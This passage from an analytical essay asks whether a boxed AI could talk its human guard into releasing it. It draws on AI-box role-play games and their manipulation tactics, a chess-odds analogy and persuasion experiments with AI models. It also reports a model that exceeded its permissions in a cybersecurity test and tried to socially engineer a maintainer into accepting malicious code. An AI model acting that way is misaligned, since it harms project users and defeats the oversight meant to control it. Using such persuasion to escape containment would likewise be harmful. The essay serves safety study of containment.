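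The modest first step matters most for the boxed AI, because an AI that persuades about as well as a median professional already has roughly the ordinary skill that the weak conclusion requires. Whether it will one day persuade better than Clinton mainly affects how close to certain an escape would be. A box also prevents the AI from using some of the abilities Linch has in mind, such as building a movement, although it may not prevent a long relationship with one guard.

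After writing most of the essay and seeing new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, Linch came to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated. Linch now leans towards treating a pause in AI development as the greater priority. This change of mind does not affect the claim about present abilities.

### Caplan and the ten words

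In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Bryan Caplan claimed that no ten words could make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. Taken literally, his objection concerns something no boxed AI needs to do. Suicide is about the hardest thing to talk a contented person into, and ten words is a very short message. A guard might talk to the AI for months, and it might ask for something she already half wants to give.

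The doubt behind the remark is more serious. People don't give up a deep commitment just because someone phrases a request well, and a guard could be deeply committed to keeping the box shut. This is a good reason to reject the strong conclusion, at least for AIs with ordinary skill.

But the same interview includes an example of words changing large decisions. Going by polls of his Twitter followers, Caplan thinks his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* has led to hundreds of births, and he wouldn't be surprised if the number were over 1,000. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the book had tipped him into having a child. Wiblin had found the decision a close call and already partly agreed with the book. So ordinary arguments can sway undecided people, even about something as permanent as parenthood, and a laboratory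 would want to know whether any of its guards are undecided about the AI.

Caplan also thinks it is very hard for a normal person to listen to a heavily biased news source for a long time without absorbing the bias, even if they know it is there. He thinks the news misleads people mainly through which true things it reports. A guard who reads an AI's output every working day is in a similar position, and a warning that the AI is biased may not protect her much.

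Caplan is confident about AI mostly for reasons unrelated to persuasion. He puts the chance that by 2060 people will have built machines with their own goals, which their makers can't simply edit, at under 1%. He also relies on the kill switch, since people have always had some way of turning their machines off. When Wiblin asked how he would feel if such machines existed, he said he would be at least moderately more worried, and a good deal more if nobody could shut them off. So he mainly disputes the premise that the AI wants release. If he is right, even the weak conclusion fails, however persuasive the AI is. The OpenAI agents that got loose in 2026 make his position harder to defend than it was in 2023, though an agent can defy its makers and still be open to correction afterwards.

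### Chess with missing pieces

Another objection is that even if the AI is far cleverer than its guard, cleverness isn't enough, because an AI that can only send text lacks most ways of acting. Similarly, a superhuman chess program with only half its pieces would lose to a mediocre player.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing handicap games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. titotal is an amateur whose estimated chance of winning an even game is about one in 1.3 million. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops removed, the results were about even. With only a rook removed, titotal needed about 20 games to draw and another 30 to win. titotal concludes that there will always be some gap in resources that intelligence can't overcome.

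Stockfish was a poor choice for the test, however, because it plays as though its opponent will find the best reply, so it avoids setting traps that would catch a weaker player. Several programmers trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with fewer pieces against opponents who make the kinds of mistakes humans make. They worked independently of the main Leela project. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the program gave up its queen in return for a single knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per side and an extra second per move. Only one, grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, 20 points to 14.

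So a clever player can overcome a far larger handicap than titotal's games suggested, if it understands its opponents' weaknesses. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that Leela learned from a model of human players in general, which was enough to beat grandmasters, and that it might do better still if it analysed a particular opponent's past games. The difference between using general knowledge and studying one opponent is close to the difference between ordinary persuasion and targeted manipulation.

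A stronger player still loses if the handicap is big enough. Without its bishops and knights, the chess engine Leela has lost half its pieces, not counting pawns. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat it at those odds after about nine attempts. The objection is therefore literally true, although someone guarding an AI may not get eight practice attempts.

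Two other features of the contest favour the guard. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran it, is sure that Leela's results would get noticeably worse with every minute added to the human's clock, and a guard can take a week to think and ask her colleagues. Players also found it fairly easy to get a draw by repeating moves. That didn't help them win the prize, but a guard needs only the equivalent of a draw, because the AI stays in the box if nothing happens.

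The comparison with chess breaks down because a chess player can't persuade the opponent's pieces to switch sides. titotal accepts that the real world has secrets, betrayals and far more possible strategies, all of which favour the cleverer side, but adds that a rogue AI caught early could face much worse odds than a player missing a queen. In a box, nearly all the resources belong to the humans, including the network connection and the authority to use it. If the AI persuades the guard, it can use whatever she controls.

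## What the AI-box games showed

People have used role-play to test whether an AI could talk its way out of a box. In an AI-box game, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they type to each other until the gatekeeper lets the AI out or time runs out. Although no one is in danger and both players are human, the games come closer to a boxed AI's situation than dictators or chess programs do. Yudkowsky played the first two games in 2002 and won both.

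### The rules

Before those two games, the players agreed on only two rules, that they would talk for at least two hours and that neither would reveal what they said. If the guard held out, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the March game, against Nathan Russell, and $20 in the July game, against David McFadzean. Yudkowsky wrote the other rules afterwards as a guide for future players, and says he had already followed those for the AI player voluntarily.

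The AI player may lie, threaten and promise anything within the story, but may not offer the guard anything in the real world, such as $100 after the game, or send hired thugs. The guard has to release the AI knowingly and by choice.

The guard may refuse for any reason or none, and may even drop out of character. But he has to keep talking for two hours, and he can't stall by demanding something the other player can't produce. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI can provide one, and both players treat it as real. If he wants a week to think, the story skips ahead a week. The AI player also decides the results of any tests, so the guard can't declare that the cure killed all the patients. The two-hour minimum applies only to the guard, and the AI can continue for as long as he will listen.

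When a critic asked what would stop the AI player from lying about the rules, Yudkowsky replied that the guard makes the final decision on what counts as cheating and must announce the release himself. Yudkowsky had the fairly narrow aim of proving wrong the people who couldn't imagine being persuaded.

### Who won

Yudkowsky announced his two wins in a mailing-list message titled *AI-Box Experiments* on 6 July 2002. Two days later he corrected an admirer who thought he had persuaded both guards in two hours. The July game had taken about four hours because McFadzean kept listening past the minimum time.

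People then began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. This reversed the stakes, since the guard would now pay for losing. He played three such games, after checking that the guards could afford to lose the money. He won the first, lost the next two and gave up. In 2008 he wrote that he hadn't liked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

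Carl Shulman, who lost the first of those three games, has since said that he meant to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about the methods. He thinks Yudkowsky couldn't have beaten anyone with a real outside reason to win. The results fit this, but five games can't show much. If money made no difference and Yudkowsky was going to lose two of the five anyway, those losses could have fallen on any of ten pairs of games. There was therefore a one in ten chance that he would lose to exactly the two guards who, Shulman suspects, cared more about the money than Shulman did.

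According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played the AI far more often than Yudkowsky, in 26 games with no time limit. Corwin approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's guards had approached Yudkowsky. Both men often got out, but not always.

A later player, Tuxedage, was a member of LessWrong, a discussion site where many players found each other. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. That September, he described two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as the AI against a guard called SoundLogic and one as the guard. So many people then challenged him that he played the two highest bidders, and he lost to both, as he reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. The first, Alexei, held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, and the second, who was anonymous, for five hours and 17,000 words. Tuxedage gives his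 overall record as three wins and three losses, but that includes his games as the guard, and he won only one of his four games as the AI.

In 2015, a hobbyist who spent much of their free time on text role-play and was playing the AI persuaded the guard to let them out after two hours and 32 minutes. Unusually, the players published the conversation. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake.

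AI players have also lost in less dramatic ways. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game of two hours and 20 minutes against a guard who behaved like a bureaucrat. Whenever the AI player suggested something, the guard said the law forbade testing it, or went to check with a colleague and came back with another question.

| Who played the AI | Games | Releases | Who played the guard |
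|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | People who doubted that an AI could persuade them |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | People who offered him large sums |
| Corwin | 26 | Many, but not all | People he approached |
| Tuxedage | 4 | 1 | Challengers, the last two chosen by highest bid |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | 1 | 0 | Tuxedage |
| Hobby role-player, 2015 | 1 | 1 | A regular role-playing partner |
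| Ra, 2024 | 1 | 1 | A housemate |
| The frustrated AI player | 1 | 0 | An anonymous volunteer |

That makes 39 games, two thirds of them Corwin's. Others certainly took place, because people mention in passing that they once played as the guard and won. Without Corwin's games, which he ran differently and with guards he chose, the AI got out in six of the remaining 13. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a sceptical essay, gives a similar impression, putting the AI's success rate at about half.

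The share of reported games that ended in release isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a guard gives way, because a release makes a better story than a guard typing "no" for two hours. One reader of Datawitch's account, who had won as a guard himself, wondered whether other winning guards never report their games. Suppose people had played 100 games and the guard had yielded in ten. If players reported every release but only one in nine of the other games, the public record would show ten releases and ten failures, so the reported release rate would also be half.

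### "No special trick"

The games are evidence about ordinary persuasion only if the winners used it. Yudkowsky has given two hints about his methods, and they seem to conflict. On 9 July 2002, when someone asked to see the conversations, he refused and added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives its holder complete control of a computer, so, taken literally, the phrase means he had found a cognitive exploit. But in 2008 he wrote that there had been "no super-clever special trick" and that he had done it "the hard way", without bribing anyone or breaking the spirit of the game.

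The later statement is much easier to believe than the password remark, which reads like a joke. A man who really had such a password wouldn't have lost two of his last three games. One reader pointed out that he also would never have had to worry about finding donors for his research institute.

Yudkowsky's statement that he used "no special trick" is evidence that he didn't use a magic sentence, but it is weak evidence on whether he relied on ordinary persuasion or on targeted manipulation. Someone who studied a guard's weaknesses and worked on them for four hours would also be doing it the hard way.

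Tuxedage seems to have relied at least in part on the second. He doubts that there is an easy, universal trigger for controlling people, but he thinks there may be a difficult one for each person, and that the AI player's job is to look for it. He blamed his loss to Alexei partly on misreading Alexei's personality. His win against SoundLogic is therefore rather poor evidence of what an AI could do without a profile of its guard.

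The 2015 game is better evidence because people can read most of it. The guard's computer restarted partway through, so the players had to reconstruct a stretch from memory. The AI player had written down some personal facts about the guard for use in an emergency but never needed them. The main appeal was a moral one about how people ought to treat the AI, and it would have made as much sense to a stranger. The AI player thought this appeal would move many people but not everyone, and that a better speaker could have done much more with it.

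Even here the separation isn't perfect. The two players had role-played together for years, and the AI player knew that the guard had a compassionate side he liked to hide, though anyone might guess that a guard has some compassion.

Other players have described their appeals only in outline, mentioning offers of great benefits, sympathy for the AI, control over the pace of the conversation, and stories so absorbing that the guard half forgets it is a game. Tuxedage considers emotion the most important element and thinks good novelists would do well. He also kept in reserve one method that made him uncomfortable. SoundLogic later told him that it would have worked if done right, but would have caused lasting resentment. A good advocate would recognize most of these methods, although professional rules limit how far advocates can go.

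### The argument over secrecy

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because he expected readers to say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and go on believing that nothing else would convince them either. The reaction to the 2015 log suggests he was right. One reader said they would never have done what that guard did, but thought somebody would.

Privacy also changes what people are willing to say. One of the two players in the 2024 game said the conversation contained things they wouldn't want on a public website, and would have gone differently if they had expected an audience. Another reader added that a guard who expects the conversation to be published has an extra reason to refuse, because they won't want to be known as the person who was fooled into letting the AI out.

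Because of the secrecy, outsiders have to take the players' word for what happened. A guard might have accepted a private bribe, or agreed to announce a release because doing so would make people take AI risk more seriously. In Byzantine Laser's forum discussion *The AI Box Experiment*, a scientist calling himself gambler1650 asked why anyone should believe that the games had taken place at all.

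The players seem unlikely to have faked the results. Shulman has pointed out that if Yudkowsky had arranged his wins with the guards, he would hardly have gone on to lose two games for large stakes. One person who read the logs confirmed that Tuxedage and SoundLogic had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous guard's game. It is harder to rule out that a guard who already worried about AI gave in a little too easily, without quite admitting it to himself.

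A reader of Datawitch's account suggested a sensible compromise in which a trusted third party would read the log and publish the answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether the AI player bribed the guard with something real, and whether the guard let the AI out to spread the word about AI safety. The log itself, which might embarrass the players, could stay private.

Secrecy has another drawback that matters more for real boxes, because knowing the AI's methods seems to help the guard. The anonymous guard who beat Tuxedage had read his earlier advice to AI players, expected him to depend on a script, and deceived him to disrupt it. The guard saw a large chance that the AI would have won without that preparation, and Tuxedage agreed that he had lost because of his own hints. A laboratory would want to train its guards on the conversations that these players refuse to publish. Babcock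 and colleagues noted in 2017 that the games had provided some data on how an AI might argue for its freedom, but that nobody had yet explored countermeasures.

### What the guards had to lose

Within days, Hal Finney, another member of the 2002 mailing list, questioned how committed the guards really were. They had said they were firmly committed, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested letting other people question the guard in public before the game and give him reasons to keep the AI in, so that everyone could see how committed he was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time.

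The doubt is serious. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that the guards had yielded despite a financial incentive not to, but in the two games of 2002 that incentive was $10 and $20. A guard who was enjoying himself, or was curious about what would happen next, might well have been willing to lose that much.

A real guard would have far more reason to refuse than a role-player, because releasing the AI would have real consequences. But as a commenter in *AI box role plays* observes, the guard might also have more reason to agree. Someone who only wants to win a game can ignore the AI's offer of a cure for cancer, because no patient will ever receive it. A real guard would have to weigh the danger of releasing the AI against the chance that refusing would deny patients a cure.

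Two readers of Datawitch's account tried to put real consequences back in. Each offered to play the guard and bet $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000. If *p* is the AI player's chance of winning, the bet is worth taking, on average, when

10,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Nobody in the discussion took it. This suggests that few people believe they could beat a motivated guard even that often, though there are other reasons to decline. Most people would hate to lose $1,000 at long odds, and several of the players who have won say the game is so unpleasant that they don't want to play it again.

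The rules also stop the guard from ending the conversation, which would be a real guard's simplest defence. Yudkowsky later described a version that would be harder for the AI, in which the guard could destroy it at any time by typing two words. He thought he had a decent chance even then, at least against someone who believed they could contain a superhuman AI, but he had never played it. Tuxedage made the game easier for the AI. He objected that Yudkowsky's rules let a guard type "k" after every message without thinking about it, or check Facebook during the game, and he banned both. A laboratory might prefer a guard who did neither, since it wants him to read the AI's answers, but he would be easier to persuade.

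*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky, if he were in an actual jail, could talk a guard into letting him go within a few hours, despite his success with imaginary boxes. That seems right to me about most guards, although prisoners have sometimes persuaded real ones.

A jailer also has superiors who can punish him, and someone else guards the front door. Byzantine Laser expected releases to become much rarer with several guards, especially once there were three. Yudkowsky had proposed games with several guards in 2002. In one, the AI would have to convince a whole committee or a majority of it. In another, each guard could free the AI alone but was only allowed to do so together with the others, and the AI could speak to each of them in secret. He said he didn't have time to run them.

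### What the AI player had to do without

The AI player is also severely limited, because he is only human, has one evening, and can't give the guard anything real. Before the game, Datawitch couldn't imagine losing to a person of roughly equal ability, and afterwards thought about what it would be like to guard a much more capable AI in eight-hour shifts, every day. If people can win under the game's conditions, a real AI with the same skill and more time should do better against the same guard, unless the real danger makes the guard more careful.

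The strict definition of winning also excludes some releases. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost because the guard never agreed to set the AI free, which was the one thing he concentrated on avoiding. But by the end he had given it the medical databases of the top 500 US hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones. He had also released nanobots it had designed into the atmosphere, after his imaginary engineers checked them. None of this counts as a win under Yudkowsky's rules, but in a real laboratory it would be a catastrophic failure of the box.

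The persuasion also doesn't have to last. SoundLogic was unsure about the release immediately after the game and, after a fair amount of thought, no longer agreed with it. SoundLogic described having agreed as more of a phase than a momentary lapse, and said it had gone on for quite a while. In a game the guard can change his mind afterward without consequences, but a real AI might already have copied itself elsewhere.

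Even guards who won came away less confident. Before his game, Alexei put Tuxedage's chance of beating him at 2%, while Tuxedage put it at 90%. The anonymous guard said less than 1%, and Tuxedage said 85%. Both guards held out, then estimated that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Alexei said that he had come close to losing, and that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. But each guard had paid $300 to play, and Tuxedage wondered whether they were convincing themselves that the money was well spent.

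### How much follows

A single genuine release is enough to refute a sceptic who says nobody could talk him round. The 2015 game comes closest to one that outsiders can check. Its guard had put the AI player's chance at 0% because he meant to keep the AI in by any means, but he let it out after two and a half hours. A reviewer who read the log accepted the result, though she worried that the agreed backstory, which described the AI's builders as competent, might have made the guard more trusting. She and the AI player thought future games should start from a neutral backstory. Alexei had the same worry two years earlier and got Tuxedage to let the guard decide the facts of the imaginary world.

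The games support the premise that a skilled human can persuade some guards in some circumstances, but not the claim that nearly every guard gives way. Two guards held out against Yudkowsky and three against Tuxedage, though both players were among the most determined on record. Shulman, who let the AI out, still favours boxing as one precaution among several.

We can't estimate from the games how often a real guard would yield. That would require researchers to choose guards the way a laboratory would, give them something to lose, record every game, and decide in advance what counts as a release. Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In the discussion that Byzantine Laser began, one participant wanted researchers to run the experiment properly, without the secrecy and with groups of guards. He suspected that this wouldn't happen soon, because the people best placed to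 do it had already convinced themselves and thought they had better uses for their time. Researchers have since begun to put AI models in the AI's role. *LLM Wardens* (2026) includes a scenario in which a sandboxed AI tries to persuade its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access.

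## How well AI systems persuade without special technique

In the box games, a human played the AI, and most of the conversations are still secret. Experiments on AI persuasion avoid both problems. Researchers randomly assign people to chat with a real AI system, measure what changes, and count the failed conversations as well as the successful ones. Nobody in these experiments guards a box, so they can't show how often a laboratory's guards would give in. But they do measure the ordinary skill the argument depends on, which is persuading a stranger through text.

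### Against debaters and canvassers

The most demanding test so far compared AI systems with expert persuaders who had money at stake. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans for all four in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

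In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a position on a British policy question from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a partner, usually for about 14 minutes, and gave a new rating. Software randomly assigned each listener a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control chat with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told listeners which kind of partner they had. An effect of 5 percentage points (pp) means a group ended up 5 points closer to the persuader's position than the control group did.

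The AI persuaders were models such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with instructions to persuade by providing information. Any debating coach would recognize that strategy. The AIs moved opinion by about 13 pp, and no group of humans came close:

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Canvassers | 19 professionals from a fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
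| Tournament winners | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after extra training | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had a lot of help. They voted on which positions everyone in the study would argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The researchers also offered a top prize of £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well the debaters did compared with the AI.

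When the debaters lost anyway, the researchers invited them back and gave them a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours with the tool, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

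Because a few people might be much more persuasive than the average, the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The best persuader's effect was 9.9 percentage points, 4.0 points below the AI's. They estimated a less than one in a thousand chance that a new persuader from any of the groups in their first two experiments would beat the AI.

The study leaves out some people who might have done better, such as experienced negotiators, salespeople and politicians. Everyone had to type, and nobody could paste in a prepared answer. The persuaders and listeners were also strangers to each other. This matters for a boxed AI because the people arguing against release would be the guard's colleagues, whom she knows and probably trusts. But an AI she had worked with every day for a year would also be somewhat familiar to her.

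### Where the advantage came from

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers suspected that the AI's ability to deliver more text in a given time explained most of the result. In the second experiment, they made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds before each message and keep it to roughly a debater's length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with a margin of error of under 2 percentage points either way.

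All that text seems to persuade people through the number of checkable claims it contains, meaning statements of fact that somebody could look up. The AI made about 37 of them in a conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups moved people. The pattern held among the humans alone, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no remaining difference between human and AI persuaders.

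The listeners' ratings fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned by nearly 12 points each. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell only about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human.

In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones.

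The link between the number of claims and persuasion may not be a general rule. It is a correlation between group averages, and the experiment changed the AI's speed and message length together, so it can't show which change had more effect. The coached debaters also don't fit the pattern well. They made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a rise of 54%, which implies an average of only four or five, yet they did as well as a slowed AI that made 12. The debaters' claims were probably more persuasive individually, and the AI made up the difference by making more of them.

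It is also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about. Listeners might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The researchers suggest another possible reason, which is that long messages arriving quickly leave people less chance to evaluate the claims and think of objections.

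If that is a large part of the explanation, it is good news for guards, who can take a weekend to think about a reply. In the experiment, a conversation ended automatically when either side went quiet for four minutes.

### What a narrow channel buys

For someone building a box, the result for the slowed AI is probably the most useful in the study. It suggests that a laboratory can remove the AI's whole advantage over elite humans by limiting how much and how fast it writes, without detecting manipulation or judging arguments.

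But even at less than full speed, the AI persuades as well as a coached champion debater. It keeps about 70% of its full-speed effect and moves strangers by nearly 10 points in a short conversation. That is more skill than the weak conclusion requires. A laboratory that would hesitate to leave its guards alone every day with a world-class debater who badly wanted something from them has the same reason to hesitate with this AI.

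Tightening the limit further may help less than one would hope. Before their coaching, the debaters made about three checkable claims per conversation and still had an effect of 8.3 percentage points. A channel that allowed a short paragraph an hour would leave room for three claims. Armstrong and O'Rourke's list of 32 permitted answers would avoid this problem, but it would also rule out conversation.

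A limit on each conversation also does little to limit the total number of claims a guard hears. Three conversations with the slowed AI contain about as many claims as one at full speed, so a guard who talks to it every working day would hear that many within three days. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, nobody has properly tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Their method also contains a practical warning. They first tried to control message length by telling the models how long to be, and the models complied only loosely, some writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset the instruction every day to correct the running average. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the data already collected, the length they asked for next was

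ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If the goal was an average of 51 words and a model had averaged 60 halfway through, the researchers would then ask for (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words per message to bring the overall average to 51. That works for an experiment, where only the average matters, but in a box it would let through some very long messages, perhaps including the one that persuades someone to release the AI. The limit has to be enforced by software that cuts messages off, not by asking the AI to be brief.

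### Claims that aren't true

A persuader who does better by making more claims has a reason to invent some. In these experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and true and false claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

Listeners could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of false claims was just as strongly correlated with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

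Other experiments have found accuracy problems. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied AIs that argued for political candidates in three countries. The models relied on relevant facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques, but some of their claims were wrong. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right.

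This doesn't mean that AIs have to lie to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. The worry is that the audience can't check claims as fast as an AI makes them. Making 37 claims in 14 minutes works out to one every 23 seconds, and even the slowed AI made one every 70 seconds. A guard who checked every claim would need much longer than the conversation lasted, and for some claims she would need an expert who knows as much about the subject as the AI does.

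People outside the laboratory also might not realize that they are talking to an AI. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which researchers added a single instruction telling Claude Opus 4.6 never to say that it was an AI. Its disclosure rate fell from nearly 90% to under 5%. A guard knows that she is talking to an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-written hasn't been found to make it less persuasive.

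### How long it lasts

Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations (about ten months for most of them). Among these listeners, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Unlike the main experiments, this follow-up wasn't part of the registered plan.

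The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans', with 14% of it remaining, compared with 5% of theirs. This is a little surprising if the AI won by overwhelming people, because opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that listeners were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

The effect fades over months, however, and a good deal of it remains after a few weeks. Faisal describes a 2025 experiment in which 42,300 British adults each talked to one of 17 AI models for about ten minutes. Their attitudes moved by 9.4 points on average, and between 36% and 42% of that shift remained a month later.

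Whether fading helps a guard depends on how quickly she can act. If she can open the box on her own during the conversation, it doesn't matter that she would have changed her mind later. If the rules make her wait, fading helps her, though on these figures more than a third of the effect would remain after a month. The AI would also have to stay silent during the delay, because otherwise it could renew the effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, suggests that even this may not be easy.

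### Signatures and donations

To release an AI, a guard has to act, not just move her answer on a slider from 40 to 53. Two sets of experiments have tested whether AI can get people to act.

The first, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. The researchers counted only people who then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, accepted updates from the organization behind the petition, and pressed the button to sign.

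The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next. According to Faisal, the larger increase was from about 21% to about 40%, so one short chat nearly doubled the share who signed.

The other test was the last of the four experiments against human experts, in which the AI competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK to raise money for Save the Children. The cause was familiar to the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could donate as much of it as they liked. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Listeners also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

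Giving away part of an unexpected £1 and signing a petition are both very small sacrifices. When the researchers offered the donors another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect. Breaking a safety rule at work is a much bigger step than either action, and Linch thinks laboratory tests are also far removed from persuasion in the real world.

In the petition study, changes of opinion came mostly from people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it but hadn't acted. In the donation study, the AI's lead came partly from persuading more people to give and partly from getting donors to give considerably more. Both results suggest that AI is good at turning an existing inclination into an action, or a small concession into a bigger one. A guard who privately thinks the AI is probably safe is in a similar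 position to the supporters who hadn't yet signed the petition.

The petition study also found practically no relationship (a correlation of 0.05), across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, between how much each combination changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. The fact-heavy style that worked well on opinions was the least effective of eight at getting signatures, although it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. The other styles included emotional appeals, making a concrete plan to act, and prompting people to imagine regretting not acting.

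The case for a narrow channel is therefore incomplete, because the researchers slowed the AI down only in a test of opinions. If giving people many facts isn't what gets them to act, then limiting the number of facts may not remove whatever advantage the AI has at getting a guard to act. Nobody has run the donation experiment with a slowed AI, though it would be easy to do.

The choice of technique made surprisingly little difference to how often people signed. The best approach, which let the AI mix all the others freely, raised the signing rate by 23.7 pp, 7.5 pp more than the worst. The researchers suspect that the hard part of persuading people to act is getting them to engage at all, and that finding the right rhetoric matters less. They had secured that engagement by paying people to have the conversation, as a laboratory does when it hires a guard to talk to an AI.

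In one recent incident, an AI model tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, though nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and helped run the experiments against human experts, published a review of two years of its research on 7 December. The review, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), mentions that over the summer, a model working on a cybersecurity test went beyond what it was permitted to do. Among other things, it tried to get the maintainer of an open-source software project, who decides what goes into the project, to accept malicious code. It did this through social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access.

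### Persuading people without understanding them

AI systems can apparently persuade people without much "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what is in other people's minds. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on a game that a persuader can win reliably only by finding out what the listener knows and wants.

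In the game, the listener chooses between three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not change each of three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development, and public trust in it. That makes nine facts. The persuader knows them all, but the listener does not know four of them. The persuader wants her to choose proposal A. She prefers another at first, say C, and would choose B if she knew everything. She will choose A only if she learns two particular facts, and she may change her mind again if she learns more.

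Suppose she wants faster development and more safety. The persuader can convince her to choose A by telling her that A speeds up development and that C makes AI less safe. If he also tells her that B would speed up development and increase public trust, which she likes as well, she will choose B instead, so telling her all the facts is a losing strategy.

The persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted in half of the games and had to ask in the other half. The researchers tried this with three kinds of listener, starting with a computer program that strictly followed its assigned preferences and answered questions but never volunteered information. The table gives the share of games in which the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

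| Listener | o3, views hidden | Humans, views hidden | o3, views shown | Humans, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the program's views were hidden, o3 did no better than the 10% the researchers allowed for chance. It revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders did and asked fewer questions. But the same approach worked on people: o3 won half the games with human listeners whose assigned preferences it couldn't see, even though it asked about their views less than once every two games. In these games, its lead over the human persuaders was small enough to be chance, unlike its lead when the listeners' views were shown.

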